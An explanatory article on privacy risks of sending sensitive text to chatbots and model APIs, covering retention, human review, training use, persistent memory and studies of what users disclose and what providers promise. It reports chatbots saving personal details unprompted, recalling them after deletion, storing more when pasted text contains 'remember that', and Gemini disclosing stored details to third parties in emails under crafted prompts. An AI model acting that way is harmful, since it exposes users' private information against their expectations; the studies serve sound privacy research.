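# Data Leakage and Privacy Risks When Sensitive Text Is Sent to Chatbots and Language Model APIs

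## What happens to text sent to a chat model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model. Most people don't run the model on their own machines, but use a website or app that sends their text to computers controlled by the provider, the company that runs the model. The text and any attached files are called the prompt. Prompts include sensitive material such as medical questions, contracts, passwords and source code. A leak occurs when a prompt, or something it reveals, reaches a person or company the sender did not intend.

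The possible leaks depend on where the text goes, and one example can show most of the route. A patient gets a hospital letter after a scan. It contains her name, her date of birth, the consultant's name and a diagnosis in words she does not understand. She pastes the whole letter into a chatbot on her personal account and asks what it means.

### From the keyboard to the model

The letter starts on the patient's device, where anyone who controls the device can read it. On a work laptop, that may include her employer. The web page may also run trackers, which are scripts from other companies that send records of visitors' activity to analytics or advertising firms. The app also sends other data with the letter. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the company collects the user's general location, device identifiers and, in some uses, the address and content of the page open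 in the browser.

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) draw a boundary around what the user trusts, usually their device, and assume that adversaries may be anywhere outside it, on the network or at the provider. The boundary can be wider, as when a bank connects its customers to an outside model and the bank's own servers are also trusted.

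The browser or app encrypts the text before it leaves the device, normally with TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The café that supplies the wifi and the firm that supplies the internet line see only encrypted data, plus its size and timing, which can themselves reveal information. TLS protects the text only in transit, and the provider's servers hold the key to decrypt it. Sometimes a contractor does the decryption. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation lists the network company Cloudflare as the supplier of the service that decrypts requests to its American and European regional addresses.

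On an ordinary service, the provider's computers must be able to read a letter to explain it. Google offers business customers client-side encryption, which lets them encrypt files before Google receives them. Google says that none of its systems or employees can read these files, and it recommends the feature to customers who want to keep Gemini away from sensitive documents. Encryption that prevents the provider from reading a file also prevents its chatbot from reading it. A few operators have designed services to avoid this trade-off, but the patient's chatbot is not one of them.

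An app from a smaller company might send a prompt through a router, an intermediary that forwards it to one of several providers. The router ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so it holds the text in readable form in between, and it has its own rules about what to store.

Normally, no person reads the text while the model processes it. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. Providers may temporarily store some intermediate results to avoid recomputing them if the same text is sent again. If the model calls an outside tool, such as a third-party service the user has connected, part of the text can be sent to another company, whose policies then govern that copy.

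### Answering does not change the model

A chatbot does not learn a letter by answering a question about it, because the model's weights stay the same during a conversation. The weights are a very large set of numbers that, together with the code that uses them, make up the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly as the model processes text, and that the finished model then uses them to generate answers. The chatbot can refer back to earlier messages because the software supplies them again with each new one.

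Text sent to a chat model can enter the model only if the provider later uses it as training material. The provider has to decide to do this, it takes some months, and even then the text would be a very small part of what the model trains on. Bradshaw (2026), in *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, gives this as the reason a chatbot does not simply fetch one user's upload for another. He adds that the risk is greater for names that the model has little other text about, such as a private patient's.

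OpenAI says that its models do not retain copies of their training data. In the same article, it says that it removes duplicates from the data to reduce the risk of a model repeating it, so repetition is evidently possible. Experiments are needed to measure how often models memorise training text, meaning that they store it in their weights well enough to reproduce it.

### What remains after the answer

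The patient reads the explanation and closes the window. Several copies of her letter may now exist.

Text sent to a chat model is saved in the user's chat history, and the provider may also keep logs. Providers retain prompts and answers for anywhere from days to years, depending on the company and the circumstances. When a user deletes a chat, it immediately disappears from their account, and the provider deletes its own copy later unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it. In ChatGPT, files that the user or the service has saved separately remain after the chat that used them is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so a scanned letter may need to be deleted separately.

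Programs called classifiers also scan the text for signs of abuse or dangerous requests. A hospital letter would seldom trigger one, but if a classifier does flag a conversation, the provider may keep it far longer than usual. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets one retention period for the flagged text and a longer one for the classifier's scores.

The provider's staff or contractors may also read the letter as part of human review for safety or quality. According to OpenAI's help page for its consumer services, authorised people may read conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Google detaches chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers, but this does little to anonymise a hospital letter that contains the patient's name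 and date of birth. Google also keeps reviewed chats after the user deletes her history. It does not train its models on temporary chats, its private mode, but human reviewers may still read them for safety.

Persistent memory stores facts about a user, which may be as brief as "has a heart condition", and adds them to the prompt in later conversations without changing the model's weights. Anyone who can open the user's account can come across these facts, and so can anyone looking over her shoulder while she asks about something else. OpenAI's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones if she leaves personalisation on.

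Providers may also use conversations to train later models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that this happens on personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, point to OpenAI's terms on feedback, under which a thumbs-up could release the whole conversation for training even after the user had opted out. Training is also the only stage from which text cannot easily be removed. If a Claude user switches training off, Anthropic stops using their chats in future training runs, but runs already in progress and finished models still include them.

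### The same letter through a business account and an API

Suppose a medical secretary at the hospital pastes in the same letter using the hospital's own subscription. The web page looks much the same and the provider's servers still receive readable text, but the contract is now with the employer. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on such data by default, and Google promises its business customers that it will not train on their data or have people review it without permission. However, the employer may now be able to see the secretary's conversations. Administrators decide how long conversations are kept, and Google gives them logs of their staff's use of Gemini.

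The third path is the API, the interface through which a program sends prompts to a model. When a patient uses an app that explains medical letters, for example, the app's developer sends her text to a model provider, and she may never learn which one. By default, providers do not train on text sent this way. They usually keep logs for a limited time to detect abuse, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists exceptions to its time limit for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services that store data under the customer's control.

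Some developers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual promise or request setting under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after the reply. OpenAI grants ZDR only on approval, and features designed for storage, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, still keep their contents. If an automatic scan of an uploaded image suggests child abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to inspect, even under ZDR. When it is investigating severe risks, OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. ZDR binds only the provider, so it does not affect copies that an app's developer saves in its own database.

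| | Consumer account | Business account | API, through another company's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the contract with the provider | The patient | The hospital | The app's developer |
| Who may read the letter besides the sender | The provider's authorised staff and contractors | The hospital's administrators; the provider's staff where the contract allows | The app's developer; the provider's staff in abuse or safety cases |
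| Training use | Usually on until the user opts out | Off unless the organisation agrees | Off unless the developer agrees |
| Who controls deletion | The patient, within the provider's exceptions | Mainly the administrators | The developer, within the provider's exceptions |

### Four meanings of "leakage"

People use the word "leakage" for at least four different events, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

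Text is most often exposed through storage and onward transmission, when the provider keeps a patient's letter or passes it to a contractor or connected service without any break-in. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the patient understood when she sent it. Outsiders can also gain access, including a thief with her password, an intruder in the provider's systems, a lawyer with a court order, or a stranger who finds a chat she meant to share with one friend. Shorter retention helps against all of them because they need a stored copy. Memorisation requires only that the letter be used for training, even if no transcript is kept. Opting out of training prevents this if the provider honours the choice, but it doesn't remove the logs.

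Unlike the other kinds of leak, inference can reveal a fact that the text doesn't contain. Attribute inference means deducing unstated facts about a writer. The patient could delete her name and date of birth, and a reader might still work out her approximate age from the type of scan and her home town from the clinic. Redaction, the removal or replacement of identifying details before sending, therefore protects less than it seems to. An eavesdropper who guesses the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets is also making an inference.

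Mireshghallah and Li instead group uninformed consent and compromised providers as "direct chat leakage", in which the model plays no direct part, and add a category for AI agents that pass on a user's data while carrying out tasks. The first grouping is useful for showing how little of the problem concerns the model, but anyone choosing a defence has reason to split it, because better security does not prevent a transfer that the terms of service allow. Their last category, in which someone uses a chatbot to gather scattered public facts about another person, does not involve text that the victim sent to a model.

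### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that information should move according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. On this view, privacy doesn't require secrecy, so patients can tell doctors intimate things without losing privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it moves (the "transmission principle"), such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law". A flow that departs from established norms is a violation on its face, but it may still be justified. To decide whether it is, Nissenbaum weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

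The hospital sends the letter to the patient in confidence. When she pastes it into a chatbot, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared) change. This is probably not a violation, because people may discuss their own illnesses with whomever they like, and she has a good reason to want the letter explained. If the medical secretary pastes the same text into a personal account on the same chatbot, it is a breach, because the secretary held the letter under a duty of confidence and the hospital has no agreement with the recipient. Health law already works in roughly this way. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) point out in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that HIPAA, the American health privacy statute, specifies proper recipients and what they may do with the information. OpenAI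 takes on some of those duties by contract when it signs agreements with healthcare customers.

The provider's later uses of the text are harder to judge. A contractor who rates the chatbot's answer reads a medical letter to improve a commercial product. The patient may have agreed to this by leaving a default setting unchanged, but for Nissenbaum consent is only one possible transmission principle, and notice and choice do not make a flow appropriate. The purposes of medicine matter too. She argues that patients who fear where their information will end up may lie to doctors or stay away. A patient who leaves half the symptoms out of a question to a chatbot for the same reason gets a worse answer. Persistent memory can break a norm without adding any recipient. If the diagnosis appears months later in a draft job application, the provider has learned nothing new, but information shared for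 health reasons is now being used for employment.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply to chatbots because it presupposes a setting, and a chatbot has no fixed one. Ganesh and colleagues note that designers used to build a system for a particular application and could fit its privacy rules to that use, whereas one general-purpose model now corrects grammar and gives medical guidance. It is unclear whether someone seeking medical guidance from a chatbot should expect the discretion of a doctor or that of a search engine. For unprecedented cases, Nissenbaum suggests mapping the five parameters anyway and going straight to weighing the interests and values at stake. This is workable but leaves a lot to the judgment of the person doing it.

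Nissenbaum's contextual integrity framework does not include use as a parameter. A provider that receives a letter once may use it to answer, to check for abuse and to train, and the subject, sender, recipient and type of data are the same each time. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Norms about diagnoses also do not obviously cover a diagnosis that someone infers from an appointment time and the name of a clinic. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that rules based only on the type of data cannot handle such inferences. They doubt that AI can infer everything from everything, because many striking demonstrations rely on poor proxies. They want regulators to limit who may receive data and on what conditions, as well as what kind of data it is.

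## Studies of what people type and what chatbots remember

Providers hold most chatbot conversations and seldom let outsiders read them, so researchers rely on conversations that users have donated or published. These users are not typical, which affects every figure in the resulting studies.

### An early count

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its makers offered free access to the models, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to share the text. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from it, at most one per internet address. A commercial Microsoft tool searched them for identifying details such as names, email addresses and account numbers. GPT-4 then labelled each conversation with the user's task, such as explanation or translation, and with any sensitive topic,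 such as health, sex or a job application. The researchers checked samples of these labels by hand and dropped the categories whose labels were right less than 70% of the time.

The tool found identifying details in more than 70% of queries. This greatly overstates how many people gave away secrets, because most of the details were names of people and organisations, and many users were asking for stories with invented characters. None of the strings the tool labelled as bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services, which work much like passwords. Almost 15% of conversations touched on matters such as drug use or sexual preferences, which this kind of tool isn't built to detect.

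The tool flagged personal details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who want something translated usually paste the whole document, including the names of everyone in it. One user pasted a program file whose header gave the author's name and work email address, and another pasted a business message naming the person who had just agreed a price. In such cases, much of the exposed information belongs to other people, who had no say in sharing it.

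WildChat probably overstates some kinds of sensitive use. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that people used its chatbot to avoid using their own OpenAI accounts, which would skew the collection towards erotic stories and forbidden requests. But its makers ran software to remove identifying details before publication, and the researchers still found a real passport number.

### Donated histories and public links

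More recent studies use data donation. ChatGPT users can download their whole history and give it to researchers, including conversations they never expected to show anyone. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for such histories in February 2026. They sorted 1.24 million messages with Llama 3.3, which they could run without sending the text to another company.

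Zaman and Garimella's study of donated chatbot histories flagged personal information in 34.5% of messages. Work and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, followed by lifestyle, mood and location. Physical health accounted for under 4%, and account credentials for 1.9%, or about 8,000 messages. The median user first disclosed something 14% of the way through their history. Disclosure hardly slowed after that, and the first half of a history contained 52% of its flagged messages on average. Zaman and Garimella also had a model guess the donors' age, sex and country after removing such disclosures, but inferring these traits is a separate problem from what people openly type.

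How much personal data people reveal depends heavily on what they use the chatbot for. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), also based on donated histories, found that users revealed personal data in more than 35% of exchanges when they treated the chatbot as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an assistant or adviser. About half of the conversations on health contained personal data. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a single mental health-related conversation exposed on average 33% of a user's personal profile on a strict count and 41% on a looser one.

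People also publish conversations when they create a link to share with a friend or colleague. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 such conversations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, found through search engines and web archives in August 2025. About 8% contained private data. Among the longest conversations the rate was 20%, and 60% of the disclosures in those came in the last quarter of the conversation. People may grow careless as they grow comfortable, but the researchers accept that the pattern could equally arise from the task, if users give background first and specifics later.

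Their 8% could be too high or too low. When three privacy experts judged 200 of the conversations, they found that the model that sorted them had missed 31% of those they considered private. The model also flagged locations about twice as often as the experts did, so its estimate that locations made up about 40% of disclosures is probably too high. Mollaeefar and colleagues call their overall figure a lower bound because people tend to publish conversations they think are harmless, which seems right.

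| Study | Whose conversations | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Users of a free research chatbot | Any identifying detail, including invented names | Over 70% of queries |
| Zaman and Garimella | Paid donors in four countries | Any personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Donors of ChatGPT histories | Any personal data | 18–20% of exchanges with an assistant or adviser, over 35% with a companion |
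| Mollaeefar and colleagues | People who had created public links | Private data, leaving out public figures and well-known places | 8% of conversations |

These rates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things, so it makes little sense to treat any one of them as the true share of sensitive prompts. Donors also have to know how to export a file and not mind strangers reading it, so people with the most to hide are probably missing.

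These rates indicate how much sensitive information could be exposed if messages went beyond the chatbot, not how often leaks happen, since a user who tells ChatGPT about a debt meant ChatGPT to receive it. The exceptions are the public links, which strangers could already read, and the WildChat conversations, although WildChat's users had agreed to share them.

### Health details in chats and in memory

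Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched the same donors' histories for health information. Their study covers 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people and, unusually, compares what users typed with what ChatGPT then saved about them.

Llama 3.3 processed the user's messages in each conversation, sorted any health disclosure into one of seven categories, and gave the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which was largely determined by the category.

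| Score | What earned it | Share of conversations | Share of memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No personal health data | 79% | 82% |
| 2 | Diet, exercise and sleep; age, sex or job given as context | 14% | 13% |
| 3 | Current symptoms; illness linked to living conditions | 3% | 2% |
| 4–5 | A named hospital or doctor (4); a patient number or a stigmatised condition such as HIV, addiction or depression (5) | 3.6% | 3.6% |

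About 21% of conversations contained some health information, most of it mild. The highest-scoring 3.6% amounted to 6,532 conversations, 632 of which contained direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers. Brazilian donors had the largest share of high-scoring conversations, at 5.5%, compared with 3.2% for Indian and Pakistani donors. Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits in Brazil's public health system lead people to use chatbots instead, though they did not test this.

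The scores rank types of information by how harmful exposure would be, but nobody tried to identify a donor from the text. The researchers also instructed the model to assume that users who mentioned a symptom, drug or test result were talking about themselves unless they said otherwise, so it will have counted some questions about a relative or a homework assignment as personal. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the model's decisions and agreed with 94%, but reviewing existing answers tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

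ChatGPT's exported files also recorded each time the software saved something to persistent memory. Zaman and Hoque found 7,051 entries, belonging to 766 of the donors. In 95% of cases the preceding message contained no request to remember anything.

The share of entries that concern health is unclear. Zaman and Hoque put it at 41%, but only 18% of entries scored above 1, where 1 means no personal health data. Most of the 41% gave an age, sex or job, and many of those were probably unrelated to illness.

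Chatbot memory kept mostly background details from health disclosures and less about illness. Details such as age and occupation rose from about 40% of health disclosures in the chats to 62% in memory, while symptoms fell from 16% to 4% and stigmatised conditions from 8% to under 5%. Zaman and Hoque's counts do not support their claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnoses. The high-risk rate was the same in memory (256 entries) as in the chats (6,532 conversations).

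A better reason to worry about those 256 is that a memory entry can put a person's job, town and diagnosis in one sentence. Conversations in this collection contained about six messages from the user on average, and the same details might be scattered over several of them, among hundreds of others about spreadsheets and recipes. Zaman and Hoque give the example, with the details changed, of a 52-year-old who runs a farm in rural Saskatchewan and attends a local rehabilitation programme for severe depression. A neighbour could probably identify that person, and anyone who opened the account would not need to search for the information.

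Summarising also drops the time frame. If someone asks about a cough and a fever one evening, the chatbot's memory records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", as though this were a lasting condition. Zaman and Hoque argue that this breaks contextual integrity, because people expect such questions to stay in one chat. They support their arguments with examples, but showing how much the risk of identification rises would require actually trying to identify people.

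An earlier study of different people found a similar pattern. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users, most of them American or European, and found that ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without a request from the user. Both teams identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" or "save", so they will have missed requests phrased in other ways, but probably not enough to change the result.

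OpenAI's documentation allows ChatGPT to save useful details "without you needing to ask", but also states that OpenAI trains it not to save sensitive information unless asked. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of memory entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained the kinds that law specially protects, mainly health data. About 35% of the participants had health information in memory. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o did the classifying and matched human judges only 74% of the time, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy.

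Researchers may not be able to repeat either study. By September 2026 OpenAI had made a summary the default instead of the list of saved memories. The summary does not show individual entries, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find them in exported files.

### Test accounts

Researchers who open their own accounts know exactly what they typed, so they don't need exports. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in June and July 2026 with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

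The researchers invented two people, each with about 83 personal details, including a passport number, a home address, a medical history, a bankruptcy and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, so that a chatbot that repeated one was unlikely to be guessing. A program then chatted on each account, asking for help with everyday tasks and mentioning the details along the way, but never asking the chatbot to remember them.

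Jarin and colleagues tested memory on its own by deleting the chat history and leaving the saved memory in place. They looked at the page where users can view their memories, asked the chatbot what it remembered about the user, and asked about each detail separately. They counted a detail as stored if it turned up in any of these three checks. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

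| Chatbot | Details recovered in any of the three ways | Details on the memory page | Direct questions that still drew out the detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 27% |
| Replika | about 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | under 1% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 details that the researchers recovered, and asking for a general summary produced 26. Only someone who already knew what to ask about could retrieve the rest. The answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, Copilot responded that it did not have the user's date of birth when asked directly, then supplied it when the question was rephrased.

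It is not clear where the unseen details were stored. The provider may keep a fuller internal memory than it shows, or the chatbot may still have been drawing on deleted conversations that the provider had not yet erased. Forty-eight hours is short compared with the time some providers allow themselves for deletion, so the last column might look better a month later. Lucky guesses could also explain some results for details with few possible values, such as relationship status, but they are unlikely to explain how ChatGPT recalled a history of ulcerative colitis after full deletion.

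Jarin and colleagues also tested pasted text. A forwarded email may well contain the words "remember that", addressed to somebody else. When they pasted text containing such phrases and then asked for an ordinary task such as a summary, the share of details stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Claude had saved no identifying details, such as phone numbers and legal names, from ordinary chats, but it saved half of them from pasted text. This matters because a lot of identifying detail comes from pasted documents, as the translation requests in WildChat showed.

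In one experiment, Gemini disclosed stored details to a third party in emails it sent on the user's behalf. With prompts designed to draw out the information, it disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, and 32% of attempts succeeded overall. The details must have come from memory, because the conversations in which it wrote the emails contained none of them. The study used only two invented people and free accounts, and these products change quickly (Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study), so the ranking of the chatbots may not last.

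### What staff paste at work

Employers worry most about source code, customer records and unreleased plans, and a case at Samsung brought the risk to their attention. In spring 2023, within weeks of the company's semiconductor division letting its engineers use ChatGPT, Korean media reported three incidents. One engineer pasted in faulty source code to find a fix, another pasted in code for detecting defective equipment, and a third submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that the company had banned tools like ChatGPT on its devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete text held on another company's servers. No one has shown that a competitor received any of the code. Samsung saw the incidents as leaks because it had not meant OpenAI to have the material, but the engineers had sent it on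 purpose.

There is little independent evidence on workplaces because employers rarely donate their staff's conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found business and project information about as often as health information, but its donors were individuals recruited online. Most of the figures in circulation come from companies that sell software for monitoring or blocking what staff send out. Their data records what people did, so it doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty. However, these companies profit from alarm and observe only their own customers, and outsiders can't check what they classify as sensitive.

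Cyberhaven, whose software tracks data as employees copy and move it, reported in 2025 that 34.8% of the company data that employees put into AI tools was sensitive, up from 10.7% two years earlier. Harmonic Security, which sells a similar product, examined a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from the second quarter of 2025 and found sensitive material in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files. Both results can be true because Cyberhaven measured a share of data and Harmonic a share of messages, and a few long documents can make up much of the data while most prompts are harmless. Harmonic's higher rate for files, like the WildChat translation requests, suggests that whole documents expose more sensitive material.

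Netskope, a network security company, reported in 2026 that its average customer recorded 223 data policy violations a month in generative AI tools, about twice as many as a year before. A violation means an employee broke a rule the customer had set, so the number goes up when a company writes stricter rules or when more of its staff start using AI, even if each person is as careful as before. Netskope also found that 47% of people who used these tools at work used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. That may be the more important figure, because the employer cannot delete what its staff send from a personal account.

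## Studies of what providers promise

The provider's terms determine how it may use text sent from a personal account. Few users read these terms, but some researchers have compared them to find out what companies promise and what they reserve the right to do. Comparing policies cannot show whether companies keep their promises, because a company can promise to delete text even if its deletion software does not work. Other researchers test this by planting text and checking where it turns up.

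### Six American developers in 2025

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening a new account with each chatbot to record what a new user would see. They labelled the passages by hand because they thought a language model would be too unreliable. Their categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and they checked one another's labels.

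King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is less direct for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that the company may review and keep what users enter to improve its AI models. Anthropic is among the six only because it announced a change of policy in August 2025, after the researchers had collected their documents. Companies typically leave business customers' data out of training, so the researchers describe a two-tier system in which ordinary users have to ask for a protection that businesses get automatically.

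King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but "indefinitely" covers different practices. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it. Meta's policy allowed it to keep chats for as long as it needed them for its products, its legal duties, or its own or others' interests. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months. All six companies also appeared to keep some chats without any time limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

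The companies also differ in how they treat children. Anthropic bars anyone under 18, though it does not check ages when people open an account. Microsoft accepts teenagers but does not train on their chats, and Google trains on theirs only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably train on teenagers' chats too. That is a fair inference from the companies' defaults, but it relies on their not having mentioned an exception.

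Companies can also combine chats with data from their other products. Microsoft listed Bing searches, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements as training material. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. The researchers had trouble working out whether using one Google product, such as Docs, produced training data for another, such as Gemini. Someone who is careful about what they type into a chatbot may therefore still give its maker training data by using its other products.

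Microsoft was the only company to state that it removes details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses from chats before training, though others may do the same without mentioning it. The terms were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were spread over at least six documents. Most companies email customers about large changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to the pages beneath it, where King and colleagues found many of the details about training.

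### What users lose by opting out

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and examines what users give up by refusing to let providers train on their data. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected documents and settings screens between 1 and 23 February 2026.

ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their chat history. Gemini uses one setting, "Keep Activity", for both history and training, so users who switch it off can no longer return to old conversations. Even with the setting off, Google stores each chat for up to 72 hours. DeepSeek's privacy policy gives users a right to opt out but does not make clear where to do it.

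Claude users can turn off training without losing features, but the setting also affects how long Anthropic keeps their text. Anthropic keeps it for up to five years with training on and 30 days with it off. The five-year period applies to copies in Anthropic's internal systems. Deleting a conversation ends this storage early, although Anthropic may already have used the text for training.

Opting out is also less complete than it sounds:

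- According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, opting out covers only new conversations.
- Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety classifiers flag to improve its safety models.
- As at OpenAI, clicking on xAI's feedback buttons can release the whole conversation for training. Christakis found this rule on a help page and not on the screen where Grok users opt out.

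On OpenAI's API, an organisation's members see the feedback button only if the organisation has enabled sharing. Christakis would like consumer chatbots to at least warn users before a click on the button overrides their choice, which would cost the companies very little.

Many people use Grok through the social network X. Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have counted prompts and answers as user content that X may use "for any purpose". According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out in X's own settings.

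### Anthropic's change of default

Providers can change their promises, as Anthropic did in 2025. Until September of that year, it did not train on consumer chats unless the user opted in or sent feedback, a policy that attracted customers who cared about privacy. In August it announced that it would train on them unless the user opted out. Existing users had until 28 September to accept the new terms, on a screen where the "Help Improve Claude" switch was already on.

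Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs, because every user had to go through the screen, but King and colleagues stress that most people keep the default settings. For users who accepted without changing the switch, storage went from 30 days to as much as five years. The new setting also applies to any old conversation they reopen.

### Who may read the chats

All five companies that Christakis studied reserve the right to have people read conversations. Google is the most direct about it, asking users on its Gemini privacy page not to enter confidential information or anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis praises the candour but adds that a warning does not relieve Google of its own duties. A task force of European data protection authorities took a similar position on ChatGPT in 2024, holding that companies may not use their terms to shift legal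 responsibility for chat inputs onto users.

Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has read a particular chat. Providers may also keep reviewed text longer than other chats. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The scores show that a conversation triggered a filter, but not what it contained. OpenAI and xAI did not give a separate period for reviewed chats.

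Anthropic, like Google, detaches chats from users' accounts before anyone reads them, but identifying details can remain in the text. Contractors who reviewed Meta's chats told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying information. Business Insider's reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw.

Christakis also asked the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak from a consumer chat. Every answer first described the risk as very low or negligible, then recommended precautions. Christakis acknowledges that a chatbot's account of its maker's practices is not good evidence of those practices. Some users will still ask the chatbot instead of reading the terms.

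### Terms compared

Each row below gives the terms as they stood on the date shown. A dash means that the source gives no clear answer.

| Provider and access | Training default | Retention | Human review | Deletion | ZDR or nearest equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | On, with opt-out | Until the user deletes | Abuse, support, legal matters, model improvement | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Temporary chats, up to 30 days | OpenAI, Nov 2026 |
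| Anthropic, consumer | On, with opt-out | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Safety, misuse, model improvement | Within 30 days, except flagged chats | Incognito chats, no training | Christakis, Feb 2026 |
| Google, consumer | On while history is on | 18 months by default (May 2025) | Safety, model improvement | Does not reach reviewed chats | Temporary chats, 72 hours | Christakis, Feb 2026 |
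| Meta, consumer | On, no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | By contractors, according to press reports | — | — | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Microsoft, consumer | On, with opt-out | Limited | — | — | — | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| xAI, consumer | On, with opt-out | — | Security, misuse, legal duties, model improvement | Within 30 days | Private chats, about 30 days | Christakis, Feb 2026 |
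| DeepSeek, consumer | Allowed, opt-out unclear | — | Security and operations | — | — | Christakis, Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI, API | Off | 30 days for abuse logs, longer for some features | Abuse cases | Automatic for logs | By approval | OpenAI, Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic, API | Off | 30 days | Automated checks by default | Automatic, except flagged or legally required data | Older models; newest only by special arrangement | Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Nov 2026 |

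The rows for Meta and Microsoft are the oldest, and these policies change often, so they are the likeliest to be out of date.

### What "we do not train on your data" leaves open

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has promised not to train on text sent through its API unless the customer agrees. If an app sends it a patient's hospital letter, OpenAI can keep this promise and still store the letter in its abuse logs for up to 30 days. Its staff may read the letter there if they suspect abuse, and a court can demand either OpenAI's copy or the developer's.

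This gap became visible when the court in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep data it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told its business and consumer customers that the order did not change its training policies. That was correct, but it did not address the concern of someone who had deleted a chat so that nobody could read it.

All five companies in Christakis' study promise in some form not to sell user data, and Christakis considers these promises genuine. The companies still send text to contractors and suppliers who work on their behalf, and users typically can't tell which of these contractors and suppliers can read it.

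### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising has made such sentences harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI personalises the ads by default, and if the user also has memory switched on, it uses past chats and stored memories to choose them. At the time, the other companies in Christakis' study presented their chatbots as free of advertising.

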